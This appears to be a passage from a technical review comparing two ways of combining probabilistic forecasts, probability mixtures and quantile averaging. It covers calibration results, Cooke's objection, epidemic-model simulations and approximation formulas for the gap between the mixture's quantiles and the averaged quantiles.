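The averaged interval is too wide at 50% and too narrow at 90%. The forecasters agree about the mean, so the second bracket of the variance formula is zero, and the mismatch is due entirely to the mixture's shape. The narrow component contributes most of the mixture's probability near zero, and the wide component contributes nearly all of it far from zero. The mixture therefore has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution, whereas the quantile average is normal with an SD of 1.5.

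For the same reason, no single pair of weights reproduces the mixture's intervals. To match them, the narrow component's weight must be 0.64 for the 50% interval, 0.41 for the 90% interval and 0.19 for the 99% interval. Granger's method allows different weights at different levels, but Wallis objected that this requires almost a complete density, and someone who has complete densities can form the mixture directly.

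The example shows that an averaged interval differs from the mixture's interval. That difference counts against the averaged interval only if the mixture is the right standard, and Granger's weights are chosen to fit past outcomes, not the mixture. The difference here is also small, at four percentage points of coverage for the 50% interval and two for the 90% interval.

### Calibrated components make an underconfident mixture

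The main objection to the mixture is that it makes good forecasts worse. Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, showed that mixing the distributions of well-calibrated experts can only make calibration worse. Gneiting and Ranjan (2013), in *Combining predictive distributions*, generalized the result and showed that the mixture is underconfident if its components are calibrated, differ from one another, and all have positive weights.

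The proof is short. Let Y be the outcome and let Z_i = F_i(Y) be the level at which it falls in component i's distribution. If component i is calibrated, Z_i is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so it has a variance of 1/12. The level at which the outcome falls in the mixture is

Z = w_1 Z_1 + w_2 Z_2 + …

Z is a weighted average of variables that each have variance 1/12, so its variance is below 1/12 unless they are perfectly correlated, which would require the outcome to fall at the same quantile level in every component every time. Without perfect correlation, Z stays too close to the middle of its range, and too few outcomes land in the mixture's tails.

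In the two-signal example, where each forecaster sees one of the two signals that make up the outcome, the variance of Z is 0.062 instead of 0.083. The mixture's 90% interval contains the outcome about 96% of the time, compared with 94% for the quantile average, so the mixture is even more underconfident.

Knüppel and Krüger measure the excess in terms of variance. For any outcome, the weighted average of the components' squared errors equals the squared error of the combined mean plus the disagreement. If each component's forecast variance matches its squared error on average, the expected squared error of the combined mean is therefore the average variance minus the expected disagreement. But the mixture's variance is the average variance plus the disagreement, so on average it is too large by twice the expected disagreement. Disagreement makes the combined mean more accurate, because errors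 cancel, but it also widens the mixture. In the two-signal example, the average variance is 2 and the expected disagreement is 0.5, so the mixture's variance averages 2.5 while the squared error averages 1.5.

The same algebra gives the opposite result when one component is true and each weight is the probability that its component is the true one. The mixture's variance is then correct, and the components' variances are smaller than their expected squared errors by, on average, twice the disagreement. If the components differ and are all calibrated, the mixture cannot be calibrated.

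Past outcomes can help to tell the two situations apart. If one component is true, errors should be larger when the forecasters disagree more. In the two-signal example they are not, because the disagreement depends on X_1 − X_2 and the error depends on X_1 + X_2 and e, which are independent of X_1 − X_2. The mixture therefore widens its interval in weeks when the forecasters disagree, although those weeks are no harder to forecast than others. Knüppel and Krüger prove more generally that disagreement and squared error are uncorrelated if the means and the outcome are jointly normal, the means are unbiased and the weights minimise the squared error. They suggest shifting all the components to a common mean before mixing them, which removes the disagreement and half of the excess variance. When the components are normal with equal SDs, as in the two-signal example, this gives exactly the quantile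 average.

Simulations in Wallis's 2011 article support the objection. In one, each value of a series is 0.95 times the value two periods earlier, plus noise with a variance of 1. One forecaster uses only the latest value, which does not help predict the next one, and so correctly reports the series' long-run variance of 10.26. The other uses the value two periods back and makes the ideal forecast, with a variance of 1. Both are calibrated, but their equally weighted mixture has an average variance of 7.94, while the squared error of its mean would average only 3.3. Far too few outcomes fall in the mixture's tails. Wallis also tried a logarithmic combination, which multiplies the densities instead of adding them. Its variance was 1.82, and across the simulations Wallis found weak evidence in its favour over the mixture.

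An underconfident mixture can still be a better forecast than its calibrated components. In a simulation by Krüger, three equally good, calibrated forecasters each see a different signal. Each has an average CRPS of 1.05, while their equally weighted mixture has 0.96, even though equal weights make the mixture as underconfident as possible. The quantile average scores 0.95, and a forecaster who saw all three signals would score 0.68. The mixture's excess width therefore raises its CRPS much less here than the failure to add up the forecasters' information, which affects both averages. Krüger proves that the quantile average of calibrated components is generally underconfident too, though it is less spread out than the mixture.

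### When the added width helps

Defenders of the mixture can reply that real forecasters are seldom calibrated. According to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), an earlier version of Gneiting and Ranjan's paper, the component forecasts are typically overconfident or have about the right spread. Gneiting and Ranjan think that the mixture's added width helps explain its success in applications. Hora likewise found that an equally weighted mixture of experts who tended to be overconfident was better calibrated than the individual experts. In data from training exercises, calibration improved rapidly as the number of experts rose from one to five or six, then only modestly.

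In the two-signal example, the mixture can offset some overconfidence in the forecasters. If both report an SD of 1 when the correct figure is 1.41, their 90% intervals contain only 76% of outcomes. The mixture's variance averages 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which matches the squared error of its mean. Its 90% interval contains about 88% of outcomes, while that of the quantile average, which has an SD of 1, contains only 82%.

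This correction depends on how much the forecasters disagree, which may have little to do with how overconfident they are. Wang and colleagues mention research finding that a mixture can remain overconfident when overconfident experts are too similar. If both forecasters in the example had seen only X_1 and reported an SD of 1, the mixture would be identical to their individual forecasts, and its 90% interval would still contain only 76% of outcomes. If all the forecasters are underconfident, no choice of weights can correct their overly wide forecasts. Gneiting and Ranjan prove that a mixture is always at least as dispersed, relative to the outcomes, as its least dispersed component.

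## The case for averaging quantiles in its own right

Horizontal averaging comes from psychology, where researchers used it to describe a typical subject, not to forecast. In *The function of the vibrissae in the behavior of the white rat*, Vincent (1912) needed an average learning curve for animals that learned at different speeds. A trial-by-trial average combines fast learners that have nearly finished with slow learners that have barely begun. Vincent instead divided each animal's training into the same number of equal parts and averaged part by part to produce what is called a "Vincent curve".

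The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* illustrates the benefit with five people who solve problems of varying difficulty. Their error rates rise equally steeply with difficulty but start rising at different points. Averaging the error rates at each difficulty gives a curve much shallower than any one person's. Averaging the difficulties at which people reach each error rate gives exactly the middle person's curve. An error curve that climbs from 0 to 1 has the same mathematical form as a cumulative distribution function, so the first method is vertical averaging and the second is horizontal averaging.

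Roger Ratcliff applied the idea to reaction times in 1979. He sorted each subject's times into equal-sized groups, took the mean of each group, and averaged the means of matching groups across subjects (Sternberg, 2023, *Combining reaction-time distributions to conserve shape*). In 1980, Thomas and Ross studied averages of the quantiles themselves. Psychologists call both methods "Vincentizing", although a group's mean is not the quantile at any fixed level.

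### Why the shape survives

Thomas and Ross showed that quantile averaging preserves the shape of distributions from one location-scale family. The proof takes two lines. Let z(q) be the quantile of the family's standard member at level q. If component i has location μ_i and scale σ_i, its quantile is μ_i + σ_i z(q), and the weighted average is

Q(q) = (w_1 μ_1 + w_2 μ_2 + …) + (w_1 σ_1 + w_2 σ_2 + …) z(q)

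This is the quantile of another member of the family, whose location and scale are the averages of the components' locations and scales. Schulz and Lerch (2022) give the same formulas in *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*. The proof does not require the shape to be normal, or even symmetric. The SD is proportional to the scale, so the combined SD is the average of the components' SDs.

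In *Vincentization Revisited*, Genest (1992) treated shape preservation as the purpose of quantile averaging and proposed a characterisation, a set of properties that only this rule satisfies. Other procedures can preserve the shape too. Sternberg shifts and stretches the samples to a common location and scale, then pools them, which amounts to a mixture of aligned distributions. If the components share a shape, and the common location and scale are the components' averages, this gives the same distribution as quantile averaging.

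None of this applies unless the component distributions share a shape. Thomas and Ross recommended plotting one distribution's quantiles against another's, since the points lie on a straight line only if the two belong to the same location-scale family. Sternberg has seen no sign that psychologists run this check before averaging. The check is easy with published forecasts. Suppose one forecaster gives 84, 100 and 116 as the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, and another gives 50, 60 and 90. The first forecast has equal gaps on either side of the median, while the second has an upper gap three times the lower one, so the two differ in shape.

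Sternberg also doubts that distributions often share a shape. If practice halves the SD of a subject's reaction times, the shape stays the same only if the average cubed deviation from the mean falls to exactly an eighth of its earlier value and the average fourth power of the deviation to exactly a sixteenth. Sternberg finds this coincidence implausible without specific evidence. Forecasters who all report normal distributions share a shape by convention, but forecasts of case counts, which cannot fall below zero, are often skewed to different degrees.

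For skewed forecasts, the result of quantile averaging also depends on the scale of measurement. If two forecasters have medians of 100 and 400 cases, the equally weighted average is 250. Averaging the logarithms of the medians and converting back gives 200. Thomas and Ross discussed averaging quantiles on transformed scales like this. The mixture does not require choosing a scale, because the probability of at most 250 cases is the same on the original and logarithmic scales.

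Because averaging quantiles preserves the components' shape, the combined distribution describes a typical component well. It is a good forecast only if the outcome's distribution has that shape too. Even as a description, it has limits. According to the Psychonomic Society, fitting cognitive models to Vincentized data does not yield better parameter estimates than more ordinary methods do.

### One random level for every component

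A more general argument uses a simulation that draws a random number U, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and takes each component's quantile at that level, so that X_1 = Q_1(U), X_2 = Q_2(U) and so on. Taken alone, X_i is a draw from component i, because it is at or below Q_i(q) exactly when U is at or below q. Their weighted average X is at or below the averaged quantile Q(q) in exactly the same cases, so X is a draw from the quantile average. In the running example, with components of mean 100 and SD 10 and of mean 120 and SD 5, a U of 0.9 gives 112.8 and 126.4, and their average is 119.6.

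We can also use the same U to draw from the mixture by picking one of X_1, X_2 and the rest at random, with probability w_i for X_i, instead of averaging them. We call the result M. For any given U, the expected value of M is X, so a draw from the mixture is a draw from the quantile average plus an error that averages zero.

Two results that Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler report in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* follow immediately. The two combined forecasts have the same mean, and the mixture's variance is never the smaller. The difference between the variances is the average, over all levels q, of

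w_1 (Q_1(q) − Q(q))² + w_2 (Q_2(q) − Q(q))² + …

In the running example, the components' quantiles differ by 20 − 5z, where z is the standard normal quantile, and each lies half that distance from their average. The mean of the squared distance, (20 − 5z)²/4, is (400 + 25)/4 = 106.25, which equals the mixture's variance of 162.5 minus the quantile average's variance of 56.25. The mixture and the quantile average have equal variances only if all the components with positive weight are identical.

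The extra error can also raise, but never lower, the expected value of any convex function (one whose graph is straight or curves upward), such as the squared distance from a target. Statisticians say that the mixture is larger than the quantile average in convex order. Some intervals from the mixture can still be narrower. In Wallis's example with two components of mean 0 and variances of 1 and 4, the mixture has a larger variance than the quantile average, 2.5 against 2.25, but a narrower 50% interval.

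Krüger extends the comparison from variance to other measures of uncertainty. Each is a forecast's entropy, the average score it would get if it were true. The mixture's entropy is at least as high as the quantile average's under any proper score (one on which the true distribution has the lowest expected score), provided that the mixture's score is a convex function of the outcome. If outcomes came from the quantile average, the mixture's expected score would be at least as high as the quantile average's, because the score is proper. If outcomes came from the mixture instead, which is more spread out in convex order, the mixture's expected score would be at least as high as before.

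The CRPS always meets the condition. Krüger's proofs also show that the CRPS entropy of the quantile average is the weighted average of the components' entropies. In the running example, the components' entropies are 5.6 and 2.8, so the quantile average has an entropy of 4.2, compared with 7.2 for the mixture. This helps explain why calibrated components produce an underconfident quantile average. The quantile average has the components' average uncertainty, but it is more accurate than they are on average, because outcomes sometimes fall between their quantiles.

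Krüger also gives a counterexample for a score that does not meet the condition. One component has mean −1 and SD 0.1, and the other has mean 1 and SD 2. The quantile average is normal with mean 0 and SD 1.05, so it gives a 50% chance of an outcome below zero. The mixture gives 65%, because nearly all of the narrow component lies below zero. Under a version of the CRPS that counts only thresholds between −0.1 and 0.1, the mixture is therefore the more certain forecast, although its variance is larger. Krüger calls such cases untypical in practice.

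A sharper forecast is better only if it does not become overconfident. Lichtendahl and colleagues add that the quantile average's shape may make it the better forecast even when the mixture is already overconfident.

### The closest distribution when gaps are horizontal

Krüger's argument for the mixture as the distribution closest to its components uses vertical gaps between distributions, whereas the squared Wasserstein distance uses horizontal gaps. If each distribution is a pile of sand with a total weight of 1, and moving sand takes effort equal to its weight times the square of the distance moved, then the squared Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least effort needed to reshape one into the other. On a line, the plan that takes the least effort keeps the grains in order, so it moves each quantile of one distribution to the quantile of the other at the same level.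 The squared distance is therefore the average of (Q_1(q) − Q_2(q))² over all levels q. For the two components of the running example, it is 20² + 5² = 425.

At each level, the weighted mean of the components' quantiles has the smallest weighted average squared distance from them. These means rise with the level, so they form a valid distribution. This distribution, the quantile average, therefore has the smallest weighted average squared Wasserstein distance to the components and is called their Wasserstein barycentre. In the running example, this smallest average is 106.25, which equals the difference between the two variances because the formulas are identical.

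The two distances lead to very different consensus forecasts. If one forecaster is certain of 100 and another is certain of 120, the mixture gives each value a probability of one half, while the quantile average gives 110 a probability of one. Which combination is more accurate depends on why the forecasters differ, and the distances can't be used to decide because they don't involve outcomes.

### Disagreement as noise

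According to Howerton and colleagues, quantile averaging is appropriate if each component is an imperfect copy of a single distribution, with roughly the right spread but a random error in its position. Averaging then cancels the high errors against the low ones. The disagreement between components comes from the forecasting process in this case and is not part of the uncertainty about the outcome.

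Suppose the outcome Y is normal with mean m and variance 1. Ten forecasters know the variance but estimate m with independent errors, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Each forecaster reports a normal distribution centred on their estimate, with an SD of 1. The average of the ten estimates has an error variance of 0.1, so the difference between Y and that average has a variance of 1.1. A calibrated forecast centred on the average needs an SD of about 1.05.

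The quantile average has an SD of 1, which is slightly too small. The mixture's variance also includes the disagreement, which averages 0.9. This brings its average variance to 1.9, or an SD of about 1.38.

| Forecast | SD | Coverage of 90% interval | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forecaster | 1 | 76% | 0.818 |
| Quantile average of ten | 1 | 88% | 0.592 |
| Mixture of ten | 1.38 | 96% | 0.607 |
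| Normal with the SD needed | 1.05 | 90% | 0.592 |

The quantile average is nearly as good as the calibrated forecast, and the mixture's score is only about 3% worse. Both are far better than a single forecaster, mostly because they average out the errors in the centre, which they do equally well.

The advantage of quantile averaging depends on the number of forecasters. With n forecasters and a noise variance of v, the right variance for the combined forecast is 1 + v/n. The quantile average's variance is too small by v/n, and the mixture's is too large by v(n − 2)/n on average. With two forecasters, the mixture has the right average variance, while the quantile average's 90% interval covers only 82% of outcomes when v is 1. With three, the two errors are equal in size, and with four or more, the quantile average is closer. As n grows, the quantile average approaches the true distribution,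 while the mixture's SD approaches 1.41 when v is 1.

The forecasters in the example are overconfident because they report the uncertainty about Y but ignore the errors in their estimates. If they allowed for those errors, each would report a variance of 2. The quantile average's 90% interval would cover about 97% of outcomes and the mixture's about 99%. Neither method would be calibrated, but quantile averaging would still be the better choice.

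Some sets of forecasts nearly satisfy the premise by design. Schulz and Lerch combine forecasts from "deep ensembles", which consist of one kind of neural network trained several times from different random starting points. Since the networks differ only in this randomness, Schulz and Lerch expect no systematic differences between the forecasts, so they weight them equally.

### Cooke's objection

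Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, argues that quantile averaging is generally the wrong way to combine experts. One argument concerns densities. A density is the slope of the cumulative distribution function, so the slope of the quantile curve Q_i at level q is 1 divided by component i's density at Q_i(q). Averaging the quantiles averages these slopes. If f is the combined density and f_i the density of component i,

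1/f(Q(q)) = w_1/f_1(Q_1(q)) + w_2/f_2(Q_2(q)) + …

The combined density is therefore a harmonic mean of the components' densities at matching quantiles. A harmonic mean lies close to the smallest of its inputs. The harmonic mean of 0.01 and 0.99 is 0.0198, whereas their ordinary average is 0.5. Cooke concludes that the combined distribution function rises slowly at both ends, which concentrates the distribution in the middle.

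The formula is correct, but it does not show that the result is too narrow. Its densities are taken at different values of x. At the median of the running example, they are 0.040 at a count of 100 and 0.080 at a count of 120, and their harmonic mean is 0.053. The harmonic mean is closer to the smaller density, which belongs to the wider component, and this makes the combined distribution wider. Cooke also suggests that one very confident expert in a large panel can shrink the combined interval. But the width of that interval is the average of the experts' widths, so with equal weights, one expert among ten can make it at most a tenth narrower than it would be if that expert's interval were as wide as the others' average.

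Cooke's argument about variance is stronger. The variance of the quantile average is at most the average variance of the components, and disagreement among them adds nothing to it. The X_i rise and fall together because they are all computed from the same U, but their correlation is below 1 if their shapes differ, and the combined SD is then below the average SD. Cooke's example uses a uniform variable and its tenth power, each rescaled to a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.66, so the variance of their quantile average is 0.83.

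This calculation does not use the components' means, so moving the forecasters further apart shifts the centre of the quantile average but leaves its spread unchanged. If component 2 in the running example had a mean of 200 instead of 120, the quantile average would have a mean of 150, an SD of 7.5 and a 90% interval from 137.7 to 162.3. Under component 1, the chance of a count above 137.7 is less than 1 in 10,000, and under component 2, the chance of a count below 162.3 is even smaller, so both forecasters would consider a count in the combined interval almost impossible. The mixture would have an SD of 51. Cooke supports the argument with data from 49 expert panels, in which averaged quantiles were often overconfident.

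Cooke accepts quantile averaging for interpolation, where the distributions describe different quantities. In one application, experts gave their uncertainty about how widely a plume of pollution spreads at several distances downwind. Suppose the spread has a mean of 800 metres and an SD of 200 at 10 km, and a mean of 1,400 metres and an SD of 300 at 20 km. At 15 km, the mixture would have an SD of 394, larger than at either distance. Quantile averaging gives a mean of 1,100 and, if the shapes match, an SD of 250, which is reasonable because the difference between the two means is a known trend with distance and adds no uncertainty at 15 km.

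The noise premise partly answers Cooke, because it also gives a reason to remove the forecasters' disagreement. But under the premise, the disagreement shows how large the individual errors are, and therefore how uncertain the average centre is. If n equally weighted forecasters have a disagreement of D, measured as the variance of their means around the combined mean, the estimated error variance of the combined mean is D/(n − 1). The combined forecast should add this amount to the average variance, whereas the mixture adds all of D and the quantile average adds nothing.

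With ten forecasters, the correct addition to the variance is D/9, and omitting it usually does little harm. With two, it is all of D, which is also what the mixture adds. Cooke's objection therefore holds for two forecasters with means of 100 and 200, even if the difference is pure noise. It can also hold for ten. If five forecasters have a mean of 100 and five a mean of 200, all with an SD of 10, then D is 2,500 and the SD needed is 19, almost twice that of the quantile average. Even if the differences between forecasters are pure noise, quantile averaging is safe only if D/(n − 1) is small compared with the variance the forecasters report.

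### Shared errors and rival scenarios

Averaging cancels independent errors but not shared ones. Suppose that half of the error variance in the ten-forecaster example comes from a mistake that all ten make, perhaps because they rely on the same faulty data. The variance needed is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.05 = 1.55. The quantile average still has a variance of 1, and its 90% interval covers 81% of outcomes. The mixture's average variance is 1.45, and its interval covers a little under 89%. The mixture does better only because the disagreement among forecasters happens to be about as large as the shared error. Disagreement does not measure shared error, and if all the error were shared, both methods would return the forecast that everyone had made. Deep ensembles carry this risk because averaging networks trained on the same data reduces the error from random starts but not the error from faults in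 the data.

Private information also violates the premise, but with the opposite effect: it makes the quantile average underconfident, as in the two-signal example.

Rival scenarios violate it most clearly. Howerton and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000. Four models forecast the total number of infections over 52 weeks and the peak weekly number, using average transmission rates of 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. In one version, two models assumed permanent immunity and two assumed that immunity lasts 26 weeks on average. If immunity wanes, the disease either dies out after the first wave, with 500 to 1,000 infections in total, or persists, with 1,500 to 2,000.

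The mixture of the four forecasts kept a peak between 1,500 and 2,000 total infections. Quantile averaging put the peak between 1,000 and 1,500, in the gap between the two possibilities. Howerton and colleagues then simulated 1,000 outcomes for each of ten futures, which combined five transmission rates with permanent or waning immunity. The mixture had the better CRPS for 84% of the outcomes. When all four models treated immunity the same way, the two methods gave similar distributions for total infections.

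The results for peak weekly infections were different. Later waves are smaller than the first, so waning immunity hardly affects the peak, and the models differed mainly in their transmission rates. The quantile average had the better CRPS for 54% of outcomes, and for 71% when the true transmission rate was the mean of the four models' rates. These percentages don't reflect the size of the wins, and they depend on the futures chosen. The 71% comes from futures that match the noise premise, and the 84% from futures in which half the models were wrong about immunity.

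Howerton and colleagues also added a fifth model with an unusually high transmission rate of 2.4. It pulled both combined forecasts of the peak upward and widened the mixture, but it hardly changed the width of the quantile average. That stability is helpful if the outlying model contains a technical error but harmful if it reflects real scientific doubt. One remedy for the mixture is to discard the highest and lowest component probabilities at each value before averaging. The trimmed mixture beat the untrimmed one for 69% of outcomes. The most extreme trimming keeps only the median component at each point, and the vertical and horizontal methods then usually give the same result.

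Forecasts in a single set can differ both because of noise and because they assume different scenarios. Howerton and colleagues suggest that models may fall into groups with similar assumptions, in which case one method should be used within groups and another across them. If five models assume that schools will close and five that they will stay open, one can average the quantiles within each group, which removes the modellers' random differences, and then mix the two resulting distributions, weighting each by the probability of its scenario.

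## How far the averaged quantile lies from the mixture's quantile

People who regard the mixture as the correct combination, but average quantiles because it is easier, are using an approximation. If they know the full component distributions, they can calculate its error. The gap is Q_mix(q) − Q(q), where Q_mix(q) is the mixture's quantile at level q and Q(q) is the averaged quantile, as before. A positive gap means the averaged quantile is too low.

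*Mixing it up* (2024), a paper on inflation risk, uses a numerical search to find the mixture's quantile. Such a search gives the exact gap between the averaged quantile and the mixture's quantile, but an approximate formula shows what the gap depends on.

### Both quantiles lie between the components' quantiles

At level q, the averaged quantile and the mixture's quantile both lie between a, the smallest of the component quantiles Q_i(q), and b, the largest. The averaged quantile lies in this range because its weights are non-negative and sum to one. For the mixture's quantile, note that a is at or below every Q_i(q), so under each component the probability of an outcome of a or less is at most q. The mixture's probability is a weighted average of these, so it is also at most q. By the same argument, the mixture's probability of an outcome of b or less is at least q, so its cumulative distribution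 function reaches q somewhere between a and b.

*Minimum Wasserstein Distance Estimator under Finite Location-scale Mixtures* (2021) proves this result and uses it to start the numerical search, which repeatedly halves the range from a to b. The result also means that the gap can't exceed the distance from the averaged quantile to the farthest component quantile. If all the components have the same quantile at level q, the gap there is zero, however much they differ at other levels.

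Bernard and Vanduffel (2014), in *Quantile of a Mixture*, locate the mixture's quantile more precisely for two components. If both distribution functions are continuous and strictly increasing, the mixture's q-quantile is the value at which their weighted average equals q. For example, if the components are equally weighted normals with SD 1 and means −1 and 1, the mixture's 95% quantile is 2.28, which is the 99.95% quantile of the lower component and the 90.05% quantile of the upper one.

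### A formula for small disagreements

Suppose the mixture gives a probability of 93% to outcomes at or below the averaged 95% quantile. The mixture's own 95% quantile is then higher, and the distance between the two is the missing two percentage points of probability divided by the mixture's average density between them. *Segmenting Time Series via Self-Normalization* (2021) uses the same reasoning to get an exact expression for the distance between a mixture's quantile and a component's. The expression contains a density at an unknown point, so a usable formula needs approximations.

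Let d_i = Q_i(q) − Q(q) be component i's distance from the averaged quantile. Let f_i be that component's density at its own quantile, and f_i' the slope of the density there. Component i gives a probability of exactly q to outcomes up to Q_i(q). Moving down from there by d_i removes a probability of about f_i d_i, with a correction if the density is not flat:

F_i(Q(q)) ≈ q − f_i d_i + ½ f_i' d_i²

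The missing probability is q minus the weighted average of these values, or A − B/2, where

A = w_1 f_1 d_1 + w_2 f_2 d_2 + …

B = w_1 f_1' d_1² + w_2 f_2' d_2² + …

Dividing by the average density, f = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + …, gives

gap ≈ (A − B/2) / f

A measures how much the components' densities differ. The weighted average of the d_i is zero, so A is zero if all the densities are equal. Otherwise, it moves the mixture's quantile towards those of the components with the higher densities, because their probabilities change fastest as x changes. If B is negligible, the mixture's quantile is a weighted average of the component quantiles, with weights proportional to w_i f_i instead of w_i. *KReF* (Zhang and Su, 2026) derives the two-component version, which is exact where the distribution functions are straight lines.

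B measures the effect of sloping densities. Above a distribution's peak the density falls, so f_i' is negative and −B/2 is positive. If a component's quantile is above the average, its cumulative probability at the average is below the quantile's level by more than f_i d_i, because the density is higher towards the peak. A component whose quantile is below the average exceeds that level by less than it would if its density were flat. Both effects lower the mixture's cumulative probability at the averaged quantile, which moves the mixture's own quantile farther out.

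The formula omits terms in the cubes of the distances. It also assumes that the components have similar densities at level q. If they don't, A/f alone may be a large shift, and the distances in B should be measured from the shifted value, not from the averaged quantile.

Credit-risk researchers reached an equivalent formula from a different starting point. As the shared-level simulation showed, a draw from the mixture is a draw from the quantile average plus an error that averages zero. Voropaev (2009), in *Analytical Framework for Credit Portfolios. Part I*, works out how a small error of this kind shifts a quantile. Applied to the mixture, the result is

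gap ≈ −½ (rate of change of s² with x) − ½ s² f'/f

Here s² is the weighted variance of the component quantiles at the level whose averaged quantile is x. In this version, f is the density of the quantile average at x and f' is its slope. For small disagreements, the two terms match A/f and −B/(2f). Emmer and Tasche give the same two terms in *Calculating credit risk capital charges with the one-factor model* and trace them to work by Gouriéroux and others in 2000 and by Martin and Wilde in 2002. Banks use the formula to estimate how much the risks of individual loans add to a portfolio's value-at-risk. For combined forecasts, the formula implies that the gap is roughly proportional to the square of the disagreement, so halving the disagreement cuts the gap to about a quarter.

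### Normal forecasts with different means

If normal components have the same SD, σ, their quantiles are equally far apart at every level. The variance s² is then the variance of their means, and its rate of change is zero. For a normal density, f'/f is −z/σ, where z is the standard normal quantile at level q. The formula becomes

gap ≈ z s² / (2σ)

The gap is zero at the median and grows towards both tails, where the averaged quantile is too close to the median. This happens because the mixture has a larger SD, √(σ² + s²), which is about σ + s²/(2σ) when s is small. A normal quantile lies z SDs from the mean, so the gap is about zs²/(2σ).

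For two equally weighted components with an SD of 1, the averaged 95% quantile is always 1.64 when their means are the same distance either side of zero:

| Means | Mixture's 95% quantile | Exact gap | Gap from the formula | Mixture's probability at or below 1.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.25 | 1.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 94.5% |
| ±0.5 | 1.84 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 92.9% |
| ±1 | 2.28 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 86.8% |
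| ±2 | 3.28 | 1.64 | 3.29 | 68.1% |

The formula is accurate when the means lie within half an SD of their average, but its estimate is much too large when they are two SDs away. With means of ±2, it places the mixture's quantile above both component quantiles, which is impossible. At that distance, nearly all of the mixture's top 5% comes from the upper component. Since that component has half the weight, the mixture's 95% quantile is approximately the upper component's 90% quantile. Moving the means farther apart then increases the gap between the averaged quantile and the mixture's quantile in proportion to the added distance, not to the square of the distance.

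A better estimate of the gap is z(√(σ² + s²) − σ), which uses the mixture's exact SD. It gives 0.19 for means of ±0.5 and 0.68 for means of ±1. For means of ±2 it gives 2.03, still slightly more than the maximum possible gap of 2.

The formula also fails far in the tails. With means of ±1, it gives a gap of 1.55 at the 99.9% level. The exact gap there is 0.79, and it can't exceed 1 at any level. *Worse fluctuation method for fast Value-at-Risk estimates* states that this type of expansion becomes meaningless in the extreme tails of a normal distribution, because the neglected terms dominate.

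The direction of the gap does not depend on the approximation. Taylor and Meng prove that when two equally weighted components have the same scale and the same symmetric, single-peaked shape, any interval around the median is at least as wide under the mixture as under the quantile average.

### Normal forecasts with different SDs

The direction can reverse when the components have the same mean but different SDs. Let σ now be the average SD and v the variance of the SDs. The component quantiles lie z SDs from the common mean, so their variance is vz², which grows towards the tails. The formula gives

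gap ≈ v z (z² − 2) / (2σ)

Above the median, the gap is negative up to the 92% level (z = √2, or 1.41) and positive beyond it, so the averaged quantile is too far from the median near the centre and too close to it in the tails. The lower half mirrors this, with the change at the 8% level.

For SDs of 8 and 12, equally weighted around a mean of zero, the approximation is close up to the 99% level:

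| Level | Averaged quantile | Exact gap | Gap from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 6.74 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| 90% | 12.82 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| 95% | 16.45 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| 99% | 23.26 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| 99.9% | 30.90 | 3.6 | 4.7 |

Wallis's averaged intervals are too wide at 50% and too narrow at 90%, so these levels lie on either side of the changeover. The cause is again that the narrow component dominates the mixture near the centre, while the wide one dominates the tails.

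The changeover moves slightly towards the median as the SDs diverge, reaching the 91% level for SDs of 1 and 2. The distribution's shape also affects it, but only a little for some common alternatives to the normal. For small differences in scale, the changeover is at the 93% level for the double exponential and the 91% level for Student's t with three degrees of freedom, both of which have heavier tails than the normal.

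Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, prove a more general result about the extreme tails. When one of two components has a thicker tail than the other, the mixture's density falls off at the same rate as the thicker-tailed component's density. The quantile average's density falls off faster if the thicker tail is no heavier than exponential. This happens with any fixed positive weight on the thinner-tailed component, so Fakoor and colleagues recommend letting the weights vary across quantile levels.

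Real forecasts usually differ in both mean and SD. If V is the variance of the means and C is the covariance between means and SDs, the formula for normal components is

gap ≈ [zV + 2(z² − 1)C + z(z² − 2)v] / (2σ)

At the median, only the covariance matters, and the gap is −C/σ. If the higher forecasts are wider, C is positive and the mixture's median is below the averaged median, closer to the narrower forecasts. For the opening example, with means of 100 and 120, the formula gives a median gap of 3.3. This is correct to one decimal place, but the formula is inaccurate in the lower tail.

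Differences in location also mattered in the simulations in *Quantile aggregation of density forecasts* (Busetti, 2014), where the combination methods differed most when individual forecasts were biased. Busetti generally preferred quantile averaging in those cases, so a large distance from the mixture's quantile does not by itself make the averaged quantile a worse forecast.

### Skewed forecasts

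When the components are shifted copies of one another, the sign of the gap depends on whether the density is rising or falling at that quantile. In a symmetric distribution with one peak, the sign changes at the median. In a distribution with a long upper tail, the peak is usually below the median, so the density is falling at the median and the mixture's median is higher than the averaged median.

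Suppose two forecasters predict when a delivery will arrive. One expects it after an exponentially distributed wait with a mean of 10 days, and the other expects the same wait to begin 10 days later. With equal weights, the averaged median is 11.9 days and the mixture's is 13.1. The mixture's quantile is 1.2 days higher at every level above 32%, compared with 1.25 from the formula. But the two combined forecasts have the same mean, so the mixture's quantile must be lower at low levels to offset this. At the 5% level, the averaged quantile is 5.5 days and the mixture's is 1.1. The formula gives the wrong sign there because it extends the second forecaster's density below day 10, where the density is zero.

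Forecasts of case counts often differ by a ratio rather than a fixed amount. For example, if the logarithm of the count is normal with an SD of 0.5 under both forecasts, and their medians are 80 and 125 cases, the higher forecast is also wider.

| Level | Averaged quantile | Mixture's quantile | Average taken on the log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45.0 | 40.6 | 43.9 |
| 50% | 102.5 | 100 | 100 |
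| 95% | 233 | 246 | 228 |

The averaged median is too high here because the lower, narrower forecast has the higher density and pulls the mixture's median down. The averaged quantile remains too high up to about the 69% level and is too low above it. Averaging on the log scale removes the error at the median and reduces it at the 5% level, but increases it at the 95% level from 13 cases to 18.

### Mixtures with two peaks

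The approximation is worst when the mixture's quantile falls between two well-separated peaks. An equally weighted mixture of two normal distributions with the same SD has two peaks when their means are more than two SDs apart. The density between the peaks may be very low, in which case a small error in probability becomes a large error in the quantile.

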